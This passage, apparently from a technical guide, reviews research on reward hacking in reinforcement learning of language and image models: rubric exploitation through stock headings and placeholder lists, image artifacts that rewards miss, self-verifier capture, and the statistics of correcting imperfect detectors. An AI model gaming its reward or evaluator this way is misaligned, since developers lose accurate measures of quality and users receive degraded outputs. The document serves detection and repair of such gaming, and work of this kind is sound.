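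A more accurate evaluator can't penalise a failure that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

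The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing every way it could mislead. This imbalance probably contributed to the decline, but the researchers did not change the weights to test that.

They did find a warning sign that needs no second evaluator. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric unaided. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger models' scores peaked, whereas GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a failure that the rubric doesn't cover.

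### Changing the criteria at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of the criteria. Each step uses a new selection of criteria, which is the same for all answers in a GRPO group. A stock phrase that satisfies the "well-organized" criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is included.

They also tracked the training with two evaluators. Every 20 steps, both scored the same answers on a benchmark outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served only as a check. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions without dropout, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

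A constant difference in strictness can't explain curves that move in opposite directions. Claude's errors could still have changed with the answers, so the researchers also examined individual criteria and read the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The table gives Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

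| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5, about ten points more than the best late result with dropout. Choosing the highest of many measurements exaggerates the peak a little, but not by ten points. Regular checks by a second evaluator were therefore more useful here than changing the reward. Results for smaller models were mixed, and each setting had only one training run.

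Dropout is less effective when criteria are nearly identical. If two criteria reward the same phrase and each has a 50% chance of removal, the phrase is still rewarded 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues improved the results further by grouping similar criteria and removing them together. They also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. On medical questions, it scored 27.0 late in training, lower than ordinary training did.

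Dropout doesn't add missing criteria, and it does little to prevent compensation. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage under dropout has the same sign as under the full rubric. In the fever example, the answer without urgent advice would still score higher on average.

### Artifacts that image rewards overlook

Image rewards have similar gaps. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with a human-preference reward, an object detector, a model that checks the match to the prompt, and a combination of the first two. No reward eliminated distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies. The researchers did not count these artifacts before and after training, so they did not show that every reward made the problem worse.

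They then compared 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. The preference reward scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. It could confirm that a tennis racket was present, but its score usually didn't change if the racket was bent.

To fill this gap, Hong and colleagues refined a prompt for a vision-language model using about 200 labelled images. The resulting reward, ArtifactReward, is the model's probability that an image is free of artifacts. It scored the clean image higher in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the preference reward raised the smaller generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.452 to 0.576, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

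The preference reward alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, even though artifacts remained. It lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 on the larger generator. A general realism score is therefore a poor substitute for counting a particular defect.

### When the generator judges its own images

Some image models can also answer questions about images, so developers can use the same model as generator and evaluator. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) defines self-verifier capture as a rise in the model's own score while separate evaluators rate its images as worse. Chen and Pan trained Scale-RAE on its own judgement of whether each image matched its prompt.

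In one version, the generator and evaluator shared weights, so each update also changed the evaluator. In the other, the evaluator kept its original weights. The shared version lowered the GenEval score by 9.4 points, and the version with the frozen evaluator still lowered it by 7.6. The images still looked coherent and varied, but they followed their prompts less closely. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

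On a fixed set of good and bad images, the shared evaluator's accuracy fell from 0.812 to 0.630 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the frozen evaluator's stayed at 0.812. But on the generator's current images, the frozen evaluator's correlation with the separate evaluators fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Stable accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't show that an evaluator still works on new outputs.

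Retraining the evaluator on its own labels helped only briefly, and the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. To repair this, Chen and Pan freeze the evaluator after 250 steps and have separate evaluators score about one image in 16, chosen mainly where the model's judgement has drifted. The GenEval score then rose from 0.495 before training to 0.602, compared with 0.560 when another model scored every image during training. Penalties for uncertain scores would not reliably prevent capture, because a model can assign high confidence to its own mistakes.

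### Setting up the comparison

To check a repair, the developer should set aside prompts before diagnosis begins and use them only for the final test. Even if the model never trains on these prompts, using them to choose between saved versions can inflate its score. Yu and colleagues, for example, report whichever saved version scored best on average across their 15 benchmarks, so those scores are probably a little too high. A developer who uses one set of prompts to decide when to stop needs another for the final result.

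The second evaluator should have no role in training or in choosing a version, unlike APT's evaluator, which supplied both the diagnosis and the reward. It should also judge some outputs without the rubric, as in the test by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Evaluators need held-out data as well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the developers adjusted an evaluator's prompt until the evaluator matched human labels on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If the full set includes the original 15, it matched about 41% of the other 39.

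Testing a model on the same prompts before and after training makes it easier to see what changed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this with 320 legal questions. After training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. McNemar's test uses just these two counts. If training had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 141 to 4 would be extremely unlikely.

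For an image generator, the developer should make the same number of images for each prompt before and after training, using fresh random seeds. When analyzing the results, the developer has to treat images from the same prompt as related, because one difficult prompt can cause several failures.

### Looking for new failures

The developer should measure every existing failure category, including those the repair wasn't meant to affect. People also need to read or view outputs without a checklist, because counts of known failures can't reveal a new kind of failure.

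In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a language model's accuracy on new problems fell during training, although the usual checks for repetition and garbled output showed nothing wrong. The model had gone from stating its answer 1.8 times per response to stating it 67.9 times. This count had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy, compared with −0.51 for response length. A program can easily count such a pattern once someone has noticed it.

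Developers can show people pairs of outputs from before and after training, in random order, and ask them to describe any differences. A new habit that affects 5% of outputs has about a 92% chance of appearing at least once among 50 outputs. If people notice one, the developer should measure how often it occurs in a fresh sample. The pairs should include some of the highest-scoring outputs, since those are the most likely to exploit the scoring method.

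### What a fall in flags can mean

Suppose a detector looks for malformed paws in pictures of cats. In tests on images from the original generator, it finds 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good images. It flags 12.0% of 1,000 images before training and 8.4% of 1,000 afterwards.

The flag rate isn't the failure rate, because the detector misses some failures and reports others that aren't there. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction:

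true failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Before training, this gives (0.120 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 10.8%. The result after training depends on whether the detector still works as well as it did.

| Detection rate after training | True failure rate after training | Fall from 10.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.2% | 5.5 points |
| 45% | 8.5% | 2.3 points |
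| 37% | About 10.8% | None |

The detector could miss a larger share of deformed paws if training removes obvious deformities and leaves subtle ones, or if the generator learns to produce deformities it doesn't detect. A change in the false-alarm rate can also mislead. If the detection rate stayed at 70% but the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 1%, the flag rate would fall to 8.4% with no improvement in the paws.

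If the images are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the raw fall in flags is

3.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.120 × 0.880 / 1,000 + 0.084 × 0.916 / 1,000) × 100,

or 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points. The fall in flags is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, but the interval doesn't allow for any change in the detector. If the detection rate did drop to 45%, the interval for the true change would run from a rise of 3.0 points to a fall of 7.6, even if the developer knew the detector's error rates exactly.

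The interval also assumes 1,000 unrelated images. If they came from 100 prompts with ten images each, and results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide, running from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 8.0.

Detectors behave differently on different kinds of output. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often language models made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had a high overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 48 responses. In a larger comparison of two prompts, the difference was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels, but 2.3 after another language model relabelled the responses.

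Using the same correction for two generators can make the result worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured an evaluator's quality as the share of correct answers it marked correct minus the share of incorrect answers it marked correct. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its quality was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. In one case study, a shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Comparing a generator before and after training requires the same caution as comparing two unrelated models.

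A detector may also flag very few outputs because it misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that finds about 20% of failures. If it raises no false alarms and flags 10% of outputs, the true failure rate is about 50%.

### Testing several categories

The more categories a developer tests, the more likely it is that one will seem to improve by chance. With 20 independent categories and no real change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement at the usual 5% level.

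Holm's method corrects for testing many categories at once. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. With 20 categories, the smallest must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to count as significant, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Crayton applied this method to 15 differences between false-alarm rates, and even the largest, 32.5 points, wasn't significant after the correction.

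The fall from 12.0% to 8.4% has a p-value of about 0.008. If the developer had planned to test only malformed paws, this is good evidence that the flag rate changed. If the developer tested 20 categories and picked paws because they had improved most, the result would not be significant after Holm's correction.

The correction also makes real damage harder to detect. If a serious failure seems more common after training, it is worth testing again on new prompts, even if the increase doesn't pass the corrected threshold. Finding no cases doesn't rule out a rare failure. If 300 outputs contain no fabricated drug doses, the true rate could still be about 1%.

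### What people have to relabel

People have to label images from before and after training, including images the detector didn't flag, to establish how many failures it misses in each set. The table shows what they would find among the 1,000 images after training in the first two cases above, with counts rounded.

| | Detector finds 70% | Detector finds 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 84 | 84 |
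| Real failures among them | 37 | 38 |
| Real failures among the 916 unflagged images | 16 | 47 |

The flagged images look almost the same in both cases, but the number of missed failures is very different. If people label 300 randomly chosen unflagged images, they should find about 5 malformed paws in the first case and 15 in the second. The developer can estimate the true rate by adding the real failures among the flagged images to the estimated number among the rest, then dividing by the total number of images. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to choose the human-labelled sample to narrow the confidence interval.

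The developer should do the same for the images from before training. The total is then 804 images, made up of 300 unflagged images from each set and all 204 flagged ones. That should be enough to confirm a fall of 5.5 points but not one of 2.3, because labelling only some of the unflagged images adds a margin of error of about 2.9 points. If the measured fall is within that margin, the developer needs more labels and probably more images.

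Annotators should see the two sets mixed together, without knowing which generator made each image, and use the same definition of a malformed paw throughout. Two people should label at least some of the images independently, since annotators often disagree about defects.

They should also record whether a paw is visible, in case the generator has learned to hide the cats' feet. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 images showed paws before training and only 600 did afterwards. If the failure rate across all images fell from 10.8% to 5.2%, the rate among images with visible paws would have fallen only from 12.0% to 8.7%.
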